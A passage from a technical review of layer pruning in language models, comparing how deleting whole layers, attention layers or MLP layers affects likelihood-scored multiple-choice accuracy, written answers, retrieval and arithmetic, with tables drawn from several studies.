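Flips are most relevant to the claim that a layer is unused in the intact model. If deleting the layer changes a fifth of the answers, the model was using it, regardless of how the average score changed. It is less clear what flips reveal about the layer's job, because many happen on questions where two options were nearly tied and almost any disturbance could change the answer. Dutta and colleagues describe flips as a warning that behaviour has changed, which may or may not lead to visible damage on a later task.

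They also measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the full probability distributions of the two models at each token of the answer options:

KL = Σ p(token) · ln[ p(token) / q(token) ]

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, with p from the intact model and q from the compressed one. KL divergence registers a change even when every answer stays the same. On MMLU it ranked compressed models in almost the same order as flips did, with a rank correlation of 0.981. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) notes that this and similar earlier studies did not fit a formula that predicts the flip rate from the divergence, or test such a formula on another kind of text. A KL value measured on web pages therefore cannot yet be converted into a number of changed exam answers.

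Song and colleagues report only accuracy for each deleted layer. Where their likelihood curves are flat, many answers could still be flipping between right and wrong in numbers that cancel out. If so, part of the disagreement with generation scoring would arise because likelihood accuracy misses these changes. Recording the answer to every question before and after each deletion would show whether this happens, with no extra computation.

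### Choosing layers with a different objective

The scoring method also matters earlier in the experiment, when researchers choose which layers to delete. Suppose that deleting layer A raises a model's perplexity from 8 to 9 but nearly eliminates the gap in likelihood between right and wrong answers, while deleting layer B raises perplexity to 14 but leaves that gap intact. Researchers would remove layer A if they ranked layers by perplexity, but layer B if they ranked them by the gap. Neither ranking is mistaken, because which layer is least important depends on the objective.

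In *Rethinking Layer Redundancy*, Kim, Yun and colleagues define pruning as a search for the set S of M layers whose removal does the least harm:

S* = the set S of M layers that minimises L(D; model without S)

L is the objective and D is the calibration text. They used two combinations. One was perplexity on C4 web text, and the other was the margin between the likelihoods of right and wrong answers on a collection of commonsense questions. For each combination, they ran seven search algorithms, from a one-shot ranking of single layers to genetic and Bayesian searches, and removed seven or nine layers from Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. They did not fine-tune the models after pruning.

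Searches based on perplexity mostly removed neighbouring layers in the middle and later parts of the network, while searches based on the answer margin removed more scattered layers. The table gives the results for the one-shot ranking, with perplexity averaged over three texts and accuracy over six likelihood-scored tests.

| Model | Layers removed | Perplexity: chosen by perplexity | Perplexity: chosen by margin | Accuracy: chosen by perplexity | Accuracy: chosen by margin |
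|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 7 | 19.4 | 40.8 | 55.5% | 58.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7 | 21.0 | 166 | 59.3% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7 | 25.4 | 7,165 | 58.9% | 55.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 9 | 32.4 | 54,071 | 54.7% | 53.3% |

In the last row, the intact Qwen3-8B has an average perplexity of 15.6 and an accuracy of 74.1%. Depending on the objective, removing nine layers leaves a model that predicts ordinary text about half as well as before, or one that can barely predict it at all. The two pruned models are only 1.4 points apart on the choice tests, so someone who saw only the accuracy scores would have no reason to suspect that one of them could not write a sentence. Chance across the six tests averages 37.5%, so both models have lost more than half of the original's lead over guessing.

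Selecting layers by answer margin also did not reliably give better answers. In the table, it helps both Llama models and hurts Qwen3-8B. Across the whole study, changing the objective and text moved average accuracy by at most 5.76 points, while changing the search algorithm moved it by up to 7.51. The objective affected perplexity far more than the algorithm did, but this was not true of accuracy.

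Algorithms that reached lower perplexity did not generally do better on the choice tests, even when they were searching for low perplexity. Kim, Yun and colleagues computed rank correlations across the seven algorithms, where +1 would mean that lower perplexity always went with higher accuracy. When the searches minimised perplexity, the correlation was negative in five of six settings, with a median of −0.27. On Llama-3-8B with seven layers removed, for example, the algorithm with the worst perplexity had the best accuracy. When the searches used the answer margin, the correlation was positive in all six settings, with a median of +0.55. Each correlation rests on only seven points, and Kim, Yun and colleagues treat them as general trends.

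The claim that different algorithms converge on the same layers holds better for Llama than for Qwen. The study measures agreement by the Jaccard index, the number of layers two sets share divided by the number that appear in either. Two sets of seven that share five have an index of 5/9, or 0.56. For the perplexity searches, the average was 0.63 on the Llama models but only 0.36 on Qwen3-8B, which is still above the value of about 0.11 for random sets. When the seven algorithms each removed seven layers from Qwen3-8B, they picked 19 different layers between them, and no layer was chosen by all seven. The study reports overlap within each objective but not between the two, so the claim that the objective changes the selection more than the algorithm does rests on a plot of the chosen layers.

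The abstract of the ICML 2026 version, *Rethinking Layer Redundancy in Large Language Models*, suggests that the calibration objective matters more than the search algorithm for which layers look redundant. The preprint is more careful and attributes the effect to the objective and the text jointly, because the two always changed together. Running the perplexity search on the commonsense questions would have helped separate them. Each experiment also used a single random seed, and two of the three "families" are closely related Llama releases. None of the objectives or tests required a written answer, so the comparison lacks a ranking based on generation.

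Chen and colleagues favour cosine similarity partly because perplexity is very sensitive to the calibration text. With cosine similarity, they selected the same layers whichever sample of pre-training text they used. The selection is therefore reproducible, but not necessarily right for every purpose. Cosine similarity does not measure the model's predictions, so it would lead to the same deletions whether a user needs multiple-choice answers or working code.

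## Why can a pruned model choose the right option but fail to write the answer?

Likelihood scoring and generation scoring use the same next-token probabilities. On a question with four lettered options, likelihood scoring needs only the probabilities of those four letters, at a single step. Generation scoring depends on which token is most probable in the whole vocabulary (151,936 tokens for Qwen3), often for hundreds of steps in a row. *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) argues that pruning does little harm to likelihood scoring but a lot to generation scoring. The paper traces the damage through the last steps of the computation, where the model turns a vector into a word.

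### From a small change to a different prediction

After the last layer, the model has a vector h at each token position, known as the hidden state. Two operations turn it into a prediction:

z = W·h

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

W is the output matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying it by h gives every token a score, called a logit. The softmax then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. T is the temperature, which is 1 by default. Lower values concentrate the probability on the highest-scoring tokens.

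Pruning changes h to h + Δh. He and colleagues measure the size of this change as 1 minus the cosine similarity, the same quantity that Block Influence uses. For small changes, they derive the approximation

1 − cos(h, h + Δh) ≈ ‖Δh⊥‖² / (2‖h‖²)

where Δh⊥ is the part of the change at right angles to h. Because the lengths are squared, a sideways change one tenth as long as h gives a deviation of only 0.005.

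The same formula holds for the logits, with z in place of h. W need not keep the deviation small, since a matrix can stretch some directions more than others. In Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, the model they mainly studied, He and colleagues found that multiplying by W made the sideways part smaller relative to the whole vector.

For the probabilities, the approximation looks different:

1 − cos(p, p + Δp) ≈ Var_r(Δz) / (2T²), with r(i) = p(i)² / ‖p‖²

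Var_r(Δz) is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its squared probability. A token with a probability of 0.6 counts 3,600 times as much as one with a probability of 0.01. The deviation therefore depends almost entirely on differences between the logit changes of the few most probable tokens. The formula doesn't divide by the magnitude of z, so a change that is small relative to z can still have a large effect on the probabilities.

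He and colleagues derive a similar result for the KL divergence, which is approximately Var_p(Δz) / (2T²). Here the weights are the probabilities themselves.

Cosine similarity also misses any change along the direction of z. If pruning halved every logit, the cosine similarity between the old and new logits would be 1, but the probabilities would be much more even. In their conference slides, He and colleagues report that this parallel part of the change often varies more than the sideways part. Some of the apparent jump between logits and probabilities therefore comes from a change in the logits that cosine similarity does not measure.

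### One layer at a time, on the intact model's text

To measure these deviations, He and colleagues repeated the following steps for each attention layer and each MLP layer, at every step of generation:

1. Run the intact model on the prompt and the text so far.
2. Replace one attention layer or MLP layer with its pruned version, or skip it altogether, and leave the others unchanged.
3. Compare the vector at that point in the network with the one from the intact model.
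4. Multiply both vectors by W and apply the softmax, then compare the logits and the probabilities as well.

Both versions process the same text, so an earlier wrong word cannot influence the comparison. The hidden states and logits stayed very similar except at the first and last layers, while the similarity of the probabilities fluctuated widely. The formulas closely matched the measured values at most depths but failed at the first and last layers, where the changes are too large for a small-change approximation.

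Step 4 makes a prediction from the middle of the network. Normally, the vector that leaves the 14th attention layer would pass through many more layers before reaching W, and those layers could shrink or enlarge the change. The probability shift measured at that depth is therefore not the shift in the model's real next-token prediction. To examine the effect on real predictions, He and colleagues compared the final outputs of the intact model with those of a version missing eight attention layers. However, their plot of similarity over generation steps covers only one word problem.

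### A worked example

Take the earlier question about which gas green plants absorb for photosynthesis, where option A is oxygen and option B is carbon dioxide. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model has a vocabulary of only six tokens and that pruning moves no logit by more than 0.5.

| Token | Logit, intact → pruned | Probability, intact → pruned |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon | 14.0 → 13.5 | 63.7% → 39.7% |
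| Oxygen | 13.4 → 13.9 | 34.9% → 59.2% |
| B | 10.0 → 9.7 | 1.17% → 0.89% |
| A | 8.0 → 7.9 | 0.16% → 0.15% |
| C | 7.0 → 7.2 | 0.06% → 0.07% |
| D | 6.0 → 6.1 | 0.02% → 0.02% |

Likelihood scoring compares only the probabilities of the four answer letters. Both models rank them B, A, C, D, and B is correct, so both get the question right. Under generation scoring, the intact model starts its answer with "Carbon" and the pruned one starts with "Oxygen", which is wrong.

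The cosine deviation is about 0.0005 between the two sets of logits and about 0.11 between the two sets of probabilities, which is more than 200 times as large. The approximation gives 0.09 for the probabilities, which is close even though these changes are not very small.

### The softmax cannot change the order

In the example, "Oxygen" overtakes "Carbon" in the logits, before the softmax. This is always the case, because the softmax gives a higher probability to whichever token has the higher logit. Under greedy decoding, where the model always writes the most probable token, token j replaces token i as the model's choice only if

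Δz(j) − Δz(i) > z(i) − z(j)

For another token to overtake the top one, the logits must move relative to each other by more than the top token's lead. This condition doesn't involve the softmax, and it also determines whether one answer letter overtakes another. He and colleagues call the softmax the key mechanism behind the failure of written answers. That fits sampling, where the model picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, so any shift in them affects the output. Under greedy decoding, a large deviation in the probabilities is at most a sign that the leading tokens have moved relative to one another.

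*Divergent Token Metrics* (2023) describes greedy decoding as a discontinuous function of the logits. A small change has no effect until another token's logit overtakes the leading token's, and then the output switches to that token. A compressed model can therefore match the original's average perplexity and still write different text. This is likely for the quantized models Dutta and colleagues studied, whose log-probabilities looked like the original's with symmetric noise added. Perplexity depends only on the average log-probability, so increases and decreases that cancel out leave it unchanged, but the written text gets worse as the noise grows. Deleting layers usually raises perplexity, so its effect is not purely symmetric noise, but the rise may understate how often the top token changes.

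He and colleagues also suggest why the answer letters keep their order. On their multiple-choice prompts, the letters were mostly not among the most probable tokens, and their very low probabilities shifted much less than those at the top. But a small shift in probability can still change the order. If pruning lowered B's logit in the example from 10.0 to 8.5 and raised A's from 8.0 to 8.7, the model would choose the wrong option, although neither letter's probability would move by much more than one percentage point.

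The low probabilities of the answer letters may also come from the wording of the prompts. One prompt that He and colleagues list ends with "Choose the correct answer: A) Venus B) Mars C) Jupiter D) Saturn", and a letter is not an obvious continuation there. MMLU prompts normally end with "Answer:" and often include solved examples, which should make the letters much more probable. Pruned models keep their MMLU scores under that format too, so low letter probabilities are unlikely to be the main reason they can choose the right option but fail to write the answer.

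A simpler explanation is that a written answer has more competitors. The right letter has to score higher than only three others, while the right first word has to score higher than every other token in the vocabulary, including near-synonyms, wrong answers of the same type and words that begin a different sentence. With so many candidates, the runner-up is likely to score almost as high, so a small change in the scores from pruning is enough to make the model choose it instead.

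### How far the right answer falls

If this explanation is correct, the right word should still rank near the top after pruning. *The Benchmark Illusion* tested this on Qwen3-8B with questions in nine languages. The experiment used Wanda to remove half of the model's individual weights while keeping every layer, so its results may not fully apply to layer pruning.

Of the questions that the intact model got right under both scoring methods, the pruned model got 28.1% right only under likelihood scoring. The share was 12% in English and 50% in Bengali. On those questions, the first token of the correct answer had a median rank of 3.5 in the pruned model's vocabulary. On questions that the intact model could not answer, the median rank was 17.

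Sampling several answers closed most of the gap between the pruned and intact models. Under greedy decoding, pruning lowered accuracy from 46.9% to 37.8%, but the share of questions with at least one correct answer in ten random samples fell only from 57.0% to 56.3%. Ten attempts will produce some correct answers by luck, so it is more useful to compare the questions each model missed under greedy decoding. Sampling found the right answer for 31.4% of the pruned model's misses and 19.5% of the intact model's. For the pruned model, this share ranged from 59% in Swahili to 12% in Bengali and Telugu.

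Adding one solved example to the prompt also reduced the pruned model's deficit in written answers, from 23.5 points to 5.5 in Swahili and from 12.5 to 1.0 in Arabic. An example shows the model what kind of answer the test expects, so some of the original deficit probably came from the form of the answers.

These results show that a pruned model can often still identify the right answer, but they provide little evidence about whether it still stores the fact. Every prompt included a passage, so the model may have found the answer there instead of recalling it.

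### How errors build up in a long answer

He et al. identify two sources of error at each step after the first. The missing layers disturb how the model processes the current token, and it also relies on earlier positions where its vectors already differ from the intact model's.

The second error enters through the attention layers. An attention layer's output is a weighted sum of vectors v(i) from the current and earlier positions, with weights α(i). To a first approximation, pruning changes that output by

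Δo ≈ Σ α(i)·Δv(i) + Σ Δα(i)·v(i)

The first sum comes from changes in the vectors that the layer collects, and the second from changes in how much weight it gives each position. An MLP layer processes each position separately, so it does not itself bring in errors from earlier positions. The errors at the prompt's positions stop changing once the model has read the prompt, but errors in the generated text can keep growing, because a different token at one step changes the input to every later step.

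The formula shows how an error can spread, but not that it must grow. Later layers might reduce it, or the next few words might bring the text back to the same solution.

A simple calculation gives a sense of scale. If a pruned model and the original have received the same text so far, let a(i) be the probability that they choose the same token at position i. Under greedy decoding, the probability that k tokens in a row all match is

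a(1) · a(2) · … · a(k)

*Component-Aware Self-Speculative Decoding in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) uses this product for a technique in which a version of a model that needs less compute drafts several tokens and the full model checks them. With 99% agreement at every position, a single-token answer matches 99% of the time, but the probability that a 200-token answer matches throughout is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. Half of these longer answers diverge within the first 69 tokens.

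Real agreement can be much lower. *ConfLayers* (2026) used a version of Llama-2-13B with some layers skipped to draft solutions to GSM8K problems. With the first set of skipped layers its search found, the full model accepted an average of 1.42 drafted tokens at a time. After seven more rounds of search, the average was 9.13. If agreement were constant and the drafts could be any length, these averages would correspond to about 59% and 90% agreement per token. Even at 90%, the chance that both models would write the same 200-token answer is less than one in a billion.

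Such figures greatly overstate the harm, because a pruned model can word its answer differently from the original and still be correct. He et al. print several answers to a problem about Natalia, who sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May. The intact Qwen model begins, "Natalia sold 48 clips in April. In May, she sold half as many". With four attention layers removed, the model's text diverges after six words, continuing the first sentence with "and half as many in May", but it still reaches the correct total of 72, as the intact model does. With eight removed, the answer breaks down into stray names and long strings of digits, and the model fails to solve the problem.

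Suppose only ten of the 200 tokens matter, such as the digits of the intermediate results, and a change to any of them ruins the answer. At 99% agreement, all ten match the original model's tokens about 90% of the time. The real figure depends on how many tokens are critical and whether the pruned model differs from the original more often on those than on ordinary words.

Automatic scoring can also count a harmless change as an error. *The Benchmark Illusion* gives the example of a question about when the Azores were discovered. The intact model answered "Around 1427" and the pruned model answered "the 15th century". The test counted the pruned model's answer as wrong because it did not contain the expected text. That answer is less precise but consistent with the first.

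The same problem affects He and colleagues' comparison of final outputs over time. Similarity was high at the first generation step, but the similarity of the probabilities then fell sharply. By then, each model was continuing its own text. After one has written "April." and the other "April and", their next-token probabilities would differ greatly even if the two models were identical. He and colleagues observed something similar in a quantized model. Its KL divergence jumped mainly because it had already answered the question and was still generating text. Giving the intact and fully pruned models the same text at every step would separate damage to the model from harmless differences in wording.

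### Results that the account does not easily predict

Pruning also damages short written answers, which suggests that accumulating errors are not the main cause. When He and colleagues removed eight MLP layers from Mistral-7B, its score on NQ-Open, where answers are typically a few words long, fell from 27.9% to 2.0%. If the pruned model agreed with the original on 99% of tokens, about 95% of five-token answers would be unchanged, so the damage on this test must be severe from the first few tokens.

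Gromov and colleagues found that chain-of-thought MMLU scores stayed flat, although this account predicts that long answers should suffer most. The result is only weak evidence against the account, because the intact model did poorly on that test and the pruned models had been healed (fine-tuned after pruning), a step that He and colleagues leave for future work. Still, writing many tokens is evidently not enough by itself to lower a pruned model's score.

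The effect of pruning also depends on the model's size. *The Benchmark Illusion* repeated its experiment on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Only the 8B and 14B models clearly kept the ability to choose an answer while losing the ability to write one. In the smaller models, pruning harmed choosing at least as much as writing. All of these models use a softmax over a large vocabulary, so the difference must come from how much pruning disturbs the logits and how large the right answer's lead was before pruning. Size is not the only factor, because Phi-3-mini, which is smaller than the 8B model, also showed a large gap between choosing and writing.

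Arithmetic is the hardest case for the account to explain. Shrestha and colleagues found that deleting a single layer can make a model get simple sums wrong at the first answer token, even when the only candidates are the digits 0 to 9. The model has written nothing yet, so no earlier mistake can affect its answer, and there are only nine wrong tokens it could choose. This should be one of the safer tests by He and colleagues' reasoning, like choosing among four letters. The deletion must have changed the digits' logits enough to put a wrong digit ahead, which suggests that it damaged the calculation itself.

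## Do attention layers and MLP layers look equally removable on every test?

Each layer adds to the residual stream twice, once through its attention layer and once through its MLP layer. Leaving out a normalisation step, the computation is

a = x + Attention(x)

y = a + MLP(a)

An experimenter can delete just the attention layer or just the MLP layer from a transformer block. If the block's input is x, its output is x + MLP(x) without the attention layer and x + Attention(x) without the MLP layer. Only attention layers move information between token positions, so comparing the two deletions might show whether a task depends more on gathering information or on processing it.

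When Men and colleagues removed the whole last layer of Llama-2-7B, perplexity rose from 7.60 to 13.37. Deleting only its attention layer raised perplexity to 7.65, while deleting only its MLP layer raised it to 12.35. On ordinary text, at least, most of the damage came from losing the MLP layer.

### Ranking the two halves separately

Much of the later work uses a method from *What Matters in Transformers?* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2024). The method calculates Block Influence separately for the attention and MLP halves of each layer. It ranks the attention layers and the MLP layers separately, then deletes the lowest-scoring ones from either group in one step.

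Many attention layers changed the vector very little. The journal version, *Uncovering the Redundancy in Transformers via a Unified Study of Layer Dropping* (2026), reports that Llama-3-70B lost only 1.8% of its performance and ran 43.4% faster with half of its attention layers removed, whereas deleting MLP layers was catastrophic. Removing a third of the attention layers from Llama-2-13B lowered performance by an average of 1.8% according to the preprint of *Attention Is All You Need But You Don't Need All Of It* (2024), and by 0.9% according to the published version. Small models may tolerate layer removal less well. When *DeltaLLM* (2025) repeated the joint removal of attention and MLP layers on Phi 3.5 and Llama 3.2, performance fell further than in the original 70B experiments.

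Siddiqui, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *A deeper look at depth pruning of LLMs*, compared removing attention layers with removing MLP layers in Llama-2-7B and Mistral 7B, without fine-tuning. They ranked the layers of each type by cosine similarity, deleted more and more of them, and measured MMLU accuracy with five example questions in the prompt. Mistral could lose up to 33% of its attention layers, about ten of 32, with no drop in accuracy. Llama-2 tolerated fewer attention deletions, but in both models, removing attention layers hurt accuracy less than removing MLP layers.

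They also ranked layers by Shapley value, which averages how much adding a layer to many different subsets of the other layers improves the model's loss. Removing whole layers by this ranking kept the loss on web text low but sharply reduced MMLU accuracy. When they removed only attention layers, it did about as well on MMLU as the other rankings, so the choice of ranking seems to matter less for attention layers.

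Siddiqui and colleagues found attention layers easier to remove than MLP layers, but they compared the two only on MMLU and web-text loss. They ran GSM8K only with whole layers deleted, attention and MLP together, and the score fell after a single deletion. Their finding therefore doesn't cover the kind of test on which pruned models do worst.

*ElastiFormer* (2024) comes a little closer, using text from GSM8K and HumanEval. It deleted randomly chosen parts of Gemma-2-2b-it and measured the change in loss and how often the pruned model still predicted the same top token. Removing MLP layers worsened both measures faster than removing attention heads did. But a head is only a fraction of an attention layer, and predicting the next token of a given text is easier than solving the problems themselves.

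### Chosen answers and written answers

He et al. deleted either eight attention layers or eight MLP layers from Mistral-7B-Instruct. Without fine-tuning the model afterward, they ran five multiple-choice tests scored by likelihood and five tests with written answers.

| Test | Without 8 attention layers, intact → pruned | Without 8 MLP layers, intact → pruned |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 85.9 → 86.0 | 85.9 → 78.2 |
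| MMLU | 62.1 → 62.0 | 62.1 → 59.1 |
| OpenBookQA | 47.0 → 46.8 | 47.0 → 41.2 |
| RTE | 72.9 → 74.0 | 72.9 → 72.1 |
| WinoGrande | 78.8 → 80.0 | 78.8 → 71.1 |
| **Multiple-choice average** | 69.3 → 69.8 | 69.3 → 64.3 |
| GSM8K | 48.4 → 36.2 | 48.4 → 0.0 |
| HumanEval | 4.9 → 0.0 | 4.9 → 0.0 |
| MBPP | 13.8 → 0.4 | 13.8 → 0.0 |
| NarrativeQA | 16.3 → 9.6 | 16.3 → 2.0 |
| NQ-Open | 27.9 → 20.9 | 27.9 → 2.0 |
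| **Written-answer average** | 22.3 → 13.2 | 22.3 → 0.8 |

Removing the eight attention layers slightly raises the average score on the multiple-choice tests, so by that measure they contribute nothing. On MMLU, the model can do without them even with no further training. But its GSM8K score falls by a quarter, and on MBPP, a set of short Python programming tasks, it solves only two of the standard 500 test problems, down from 69.

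HumanEval is also a programming test, but it can't show which of the two deletions does more damage, because both pruned models solved none of its 164 problems. The intact model solved about eight (4.9%).

Deleting the MLP layers does more harm than deleting the attention layers on every test in the table except HumanEval, although the size of the difference varies widely. After this deletion, the model can no longer solve any GSM8K problems, but it keeps 92% of its lead over guessing on MMLU and 73% on WinoGrande, which has two options per question. The softmax explanation for why the model remains better at choosing answers than writing them applies to both deletions, so it does not by itself explain why losing MLP layers is so much worse for written answers.

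Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct still answered the problem about Natalia's clips correctly with either four attention layers or four MLP layers removed, but its output broke down when eight of either type were removed. Without eight attention layers, it produced strings of digits, while without eight MLP layers, it began a plausible sentence and then got stuck repeating "your and your". A single output from each pruned model is too little evidence to connect this difference with what the missing layers did.

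He and colleagues report that the Qwen model without eight attention layers performed about as well as the original on tests that did not require writing. Mistral's partial success on GSM8K after the same number of deletions therefore doesn't guarantee that another model will do as well, even if it passes the multiple-choice tests.

### Retrieval reverses the ranking

A retrieval model turns each text into one vector, called an embedding, and finds documents whose embeddings are similar to the query's. It doesn't write or choose an answer. E5-Mistral, a version of Mistral-7B fine-tuned for retrieval, uses the hidden state at the last token as the embedding.

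He and colleagues tested it on 13 datasets with a score that rewards placing relevant documents near the top of the first ten results. Removing eight attention layers lowered the average score from 58.9 to 53.4, while removing eight MLP layers lowered it only to 56.8. (The averages recomputed from the individual scores are 58.3, 53.5 and 56.5, in the same order.) Removing attention layers did more harm on every dataset except TREC-COVID, a search task over scientific papers.

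The reversal is clearest on Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries that supplies both a retrieval test and the written-answer test NQ-Open.

| Task | Model | Intact | Without 8 attention layers | Without 8 MLP layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the relevant passage | E5-Mistral | 66.3 | 56.1 | 65.4 |
| Write the answer | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 27.9 | 20.9 | 2.0 |

Someone who tested only retrieval would delete MLP layers, while testing only written answers would lead them to delete attention layers. The two tests also used different models, so fine-tuning for retrieval may have changed how much E5-Mistral depends on each type of layer. The choice of layers is a less likely cause, because Lei, He and colleagues (2025) found in *Making Large Language Models Efficient Dense Retrievers* that the method deletes MLP layers in much the same order from E5-Mistral as from the original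 Mistral-7B.

Lei and colleagues also went further with the deletions. In their runs, the intact E5-Mistral averaged 59.1.

| Number deleted | Attention layers only | MLP layers only | Whole layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 54.3 | 57.2 | 23.8 |
| 16 | 2.7 | 24.7 | 12.9 |

The damage from deleting attention layers and MLP layers separately does not add up to the damage from deleting whole layers. Deleting eight attention layers lowers the score by 4.8 points and deleting eight MLP layers lowers it by 1.9, but deleting eight whole layers lowers it by 35.3. With 16 deletions, removing only the attention layers does more damage than removing whole layers. The remaining MLP layers may do harm when they process vectors that lack the usual attention output. The method may also have selected different positions in each case, so we can't determine the cause from these figures.

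Removing attention layers still hurt more than removing MLP layers when Lei and colleagues deleted layers from the ordinary Mistral-7B first and then trained it for retrieval, though the gap became much smaller. The intact model scored 56.1, the version without 16 attention layers 53.7, and the version without 16 MLP layers 55.3. Five other models, with between eight and 16 layers of either kind removed, also did worse without attention layers. Even when deleting layers causes large losses before training, training can evidently make up for much of them.

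### Eight attention layers are much smaller than eight MLP layers

Deleting eight MLP layers removes far more of the model than deleting eight attention layers. In Mistral-7B, deleting eight MLP layers reduces the parameter count from 7.1 billion to 5.7 billion, while deleting eight attention layers reduces it to 6.8 billion. Each MLP layer consists of three 4,096 by 14,336 matrices, or about 176 million parameters, while an attention layer has about 42 million. Even deleting all 32 attention layers would remove slightly fewer parameters than deleting eight MLP layers.

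A comparison matched by size would remove eight attention layers in one model and two MLP layers in the other. Without that comparison, the 0.0 on GSM8K may partly reflect the number of parameters removed. The difference in size makes the retrieval result more striking, because removing 16 attention layers takes out about 0.7 billion parameters and nearly destroys retrieval, whereas removing eight MLP layers takes out twice as many and lowers the retrieval score by 1.9 points.

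Attention and MLP layers also differ in how much they add to the residual stream. According to *Uncovering the Redundancy*, attention layers appear redundant because they concentrate on few positions, the vectors at different positions have become similar, and the attention outputs are small. The paper also finds this redundancy in randomly initialised models, so a high similarity score for an attention layer is not evidence that the layer has no function after training.

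Averaging could make some attention layers easier to remove. An attention layer outputs a weighted average of vectors, and an equal average of 100 unrelated vectors is about a tenth as long as each of them. A layer that averaged this way would change the residual stream little, whatever information it carried. An experimenter would have to compare attention and MLP deletions that disturb the stream equally to separate what a layer does from how much it changes the stream.

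### Does attention route while MLP layers compute?

People often describe a transformer's attention layers as routing information between positions and its MLP layers as computing with that information. The description of attention is true by design. E5-Mistral relies heavily on this routing because everything its embedding contains about a document has to reach the last token.

Lei and colleagues looked at this more closely with one query, a matching document and a non-matching one. A model that used the last token's vector could no longer tell the two documents apart after losing some of its attention layers, but it largely still could after losing some of its MLP layers. Models that average the vectors from all positions were less sensitive to missing attention layers. Averaging combines information from the whole text outside the network, so it should make up for some lost routing. These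 results are probably the best evidence for the routing idea in any of these experiments, though they come from a case study of a single query.

The other tests fit this division less well. BoolQ requires the model to gather information from a passage, but deleting eight attention layers left the score unchanged. NarrativeQA asks about stories, and deleting MLP layers hurt its score more than deleting attention layers did. These results don't refute the routing idea, because the 24 remaining attention layers could have done the necessary routing. But they show that a test's apparent need for routing is a poor guide to which deletion will hurt its score more.

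A GSM8K score of zero does not show that the missing MLP layers did the arithmetic, because removing them also ruined NQ-Open, which requires little calculation. Some earlier research suggests that MLP layers store facts. That could explain the NQ-Open result, but it would leave the loss of only three points on MMLU unexplained. *Uncovering the Redundancy* reports that deleting MLP layers impairs the model's ability to distinguish between tokens, and a model damaged in that way would fail at almost any task that requires a written answer.

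Another possibility is that many of the deleted MLP layers help turn the vector into a prediction of the next word. Lei and colleagues found that the method generally removes later layers first, which fits this explanation, as does the experiment on Llama-2's last layer. Retrieval doesn't involve predicting a next word, and multiple choice requires only ranking a few candidates correctly, so performance on both could hold up without these layers. One could test this conjecture by deleting the same MLP layers from one model and then evaluating both its embeddings and its written answers.

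### Attention layers may be dispensable only on short inputs

Most of these tests use short texts. A GSM8K problem is a few sentences long, so a handful of attention layers may be enough to bring its numbers together. In a document of tens of thousands of tokens, the model may need other attention layers to find one relevant sentence. A layer that does this only occasionally would barely change the vector on typical web text, so pruning by similarity score would remove it.

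Across the retrieval datasets, text length alone does not explain how much damage deleting attention layers does. Deletion lowered the score by 2.1 points on Quora, where queries and documents are single questions, and by 10.2 on Natural Questions, where the documents are passages. But it lowered the score by only 1.6 points on TREC-COVID, whose documents are also much longer than a question. This is a weak check of the effect of length, and none of these datasets comes close to testing very long documents.

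The question matters in practice because removing attention layers shrinks the key-value cache, the memory in which those layers keep information about earlier tokens. Siddiqui and colleagues give the resources needed to maintain this cache as a main reason to remove attention layers. The cache grows with the length of the input, so removing them would save the most memory on long inputs, which might also be where the model needs them most.

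## Which abilities are lost, and does that show where reasoning happens?

If deleting one layer can make a model get simple sums wrong, the damage may affect particular skills as well as writing in general. Shrestha and colleagues looked for such skills by removing one layer at a time from Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct (28 layers), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct (32 layers each). They tested the shortened models on three tasks with written answers: GSM8K maths problems, HumanEval+ programming tasks and XSUM news summaries. They mostly left the first layer in place because the models did so badly without it.

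Removing certain layers cut much of the models' scores on GSM8K and HumanEval+, while removing others cut very little. The layers whose removal did the most damage differed between models and tasks. Removing some early layers of Qwen or some deeper layers of Llama made almost no difference. XSUM scores stayed fairly steady, except where a deletion made the model's text break down altogether.

Part of this steadiness may come from how XSUM is scored. The usual score measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary, so a vaguely relevant one gets partial credit, whereas a GSM8K solution can lose all credit for a single wrong digit. The raw scores and retention figures that Shrestha and colleagues list for their healed models imply that the intact models score only about 0.17 to 0.21 out of 1 on XSUM. Still, the XSUM result shows that a model can lose most of its layers one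 at a time and still write text that fits the subject.

Pruning can also damage summarization more than math, depending on which layers are removed. When Shrestha and colleagues removed the last two layers of Llama and healed it with fine-tuning, the model kept 87% of its GSM8K score but only 4% of its XSUM score. When they instead removed two layers chosen by Block Influence, it kept 98% of its XSUM score.

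### Repetition does not explain the failures

Earlier studies mostly blamed pruned models' poor written answers on looping text. Shrestha and colleagues measured repetition in two ways. 4-gram repetition is the share of four-word sequences in a response that have already occurred in it. "The answer is the answer is the answer is" contains six four-word sequences, three of which repeat earlier ones, so its repetition is 50%. Self-BLEU4 measures how many short word sequences a response shares with the model's other responses, so it rises when a model gives similar text whatever the question.

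Removing early or late layers often raised both measures. Without layer 2 (the third layer, since these studies count from zero), for example, Qwen repeated itself more and its task scores fell sharply. But in Qwen and Llama, the text stayed largely fluent around the layers whose removal sharply lowered maths and code scores, so a model can evidently fail these tests without repeating itself.

Conversely, removing layer 24 from Mistral made repetition spike without lowering the task scores. When Shrestha and colleagues read the responses, they found the model gave a valid answer and then kept rambling. A scoring program that looked for the answer at the very end of the text might have marked these responses wrong, so whether rambling counts as a failure depends on the scoring method.

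### Sound solutions with wrong sums

One fluent but wrong solution concerns Gary, who buys four chickens and later has eight times as many, each laying six eggs a day. The task is to find how many eggs they lay per week. The pruned model correctly calculates that he has 32 chickens and sets up the right multiplications, by six and then by seven. But it gives 32 × 6 as 364 instead of 192, and then 364 × 7 as 2,448 instead of 2,548.

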